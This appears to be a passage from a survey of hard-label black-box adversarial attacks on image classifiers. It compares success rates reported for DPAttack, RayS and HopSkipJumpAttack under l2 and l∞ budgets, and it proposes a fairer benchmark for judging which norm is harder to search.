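In the DPAttack rows, the drop on ResNet-50 from 97.5% under l∞ to 44.5% under l2 reflects a smaller budget and isn't evidence about which norm is harder to search. DPAttack searches over sign vectors under both norms. On a 224×224 image, a sign vector with an l2 length of 5 changes every value by 5/388, or about 0.013. Its l2 test is therefore equivalent to an l∞ test with a budget of 0.013, about a quarter of the 0.05 in its actual l∞ test.

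DPAttack still did well compared with attacks designed for l2. With 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 44.5% of images, compared with 26.0% for SurFree, the best of the l2 attacks at that limit. With 5,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 63.5% and Tangent on 61.5%. When queries are few, a good direction evidently matters more than the ideal shape for the norm.

### Targeted RayS and defended models

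A second conflict is over how well RayS performs in targeted attacks on ImageNet. It was the best random-search method in BlackboxBench, with an l∞ budget of 0.03, but it never succeeded in the GuidedRay paper, even with a budget of 0.2.

BlackboxBench allowed 100,000 queries, compared with 5,000 in the GuidedRay paper, so RayS had more chances there to find a sign vector that leads to the target class. But the target in BlackboxBench was the class in the middle of the network's ranking, which should be hard to reach. Zheng and colleagues describe no special version of RayS for targeted attacks, though the two groups may still have started it differently.

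Even more surprisingly, Zheng and colleagues report that RayS and the Sign Flip Attack succeeded in more than 70% of targeted attacks against every ImageNet defence in the benchmark, with a budget of 0.03. The defences included two adversarially trained ResNets and random noise added to each query. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA succeeded about 40% of the time, and Opt and Sign-OPT often failed on every image.

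Liu and colleagues found that DPAttack succeeded on only 28.0% of images against an adversarially trained ImageNet network with the same budget, even though their attacks were untargeted and therefore easier. They allowed 1,000 queries instead of 100,000, and one of the BlackboxBench networks was trained to resist perturbations of only 1/255, so part of the difference is understandable. The result for random noise contrasts with tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which two noisy CIFAR-10 networks kept about 86% accuracy under the Sign Flip Attack. Different amounts of noise may explain the contrast, since more noise makes each label less reliable.

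BlackboxBench's ranking of the attacks fits the other evidence better than these success rates do. Sign searches also performed best on defended models in the RayS, Sign Flip and DPAttack papers.

### Which comparisons say something about the norm

A comparison can support the claim that l∞ is harder only if the attack has a suitable version for each norm, the code works for both, and the two budgets are about equally strict. Tests of the Boundary Attack, Opt and Sign-OPT under an l∞ limit don't meet the first condition, but they show that attacks built for l2 tend to produce perturbations of the wrong shape for l∞. BlackboxBench has l2 and l∞ versions of most attacks, but an attack may still search poorly under a norm it has been adapted to.

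HopSkipJumpAttack was built for both norms, but its low l∞ scores on ImageNet in the DPAttack paper are weak evidence that l∞ budgets are harder. Other groups got far better l∞ results with the same attack on the same kind of network. In the DPAttack paper, the attack did even worse under l2 on ResNet-50, while on ViT-B/32 it did worse under l∞ after 5,000 queries, so the norm that appears harder depends on the network.

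The original HopSkipJumpAttack tests are more informative because they include distances from white-box attacks for both norms. They show no consistent disadvantage for l∞, but they used only 100 ImageNet images.

A better test could use BlackboxBench, which already has the networks and the code for both norms. One would choose the l2 and l∞ budgets so that strong white-box attacks succeed on the same share of images, say 80%, and then run the best hard-label attack for each norm. A clearly lower hard-label success rate in l∞ would be good evidence that l∞ is harder to search with labels alone. On undefended networks the budgets would have to be much smaller than usual, because several hard-label attacks already succeed on every image at an l∞ budget of 0.05.
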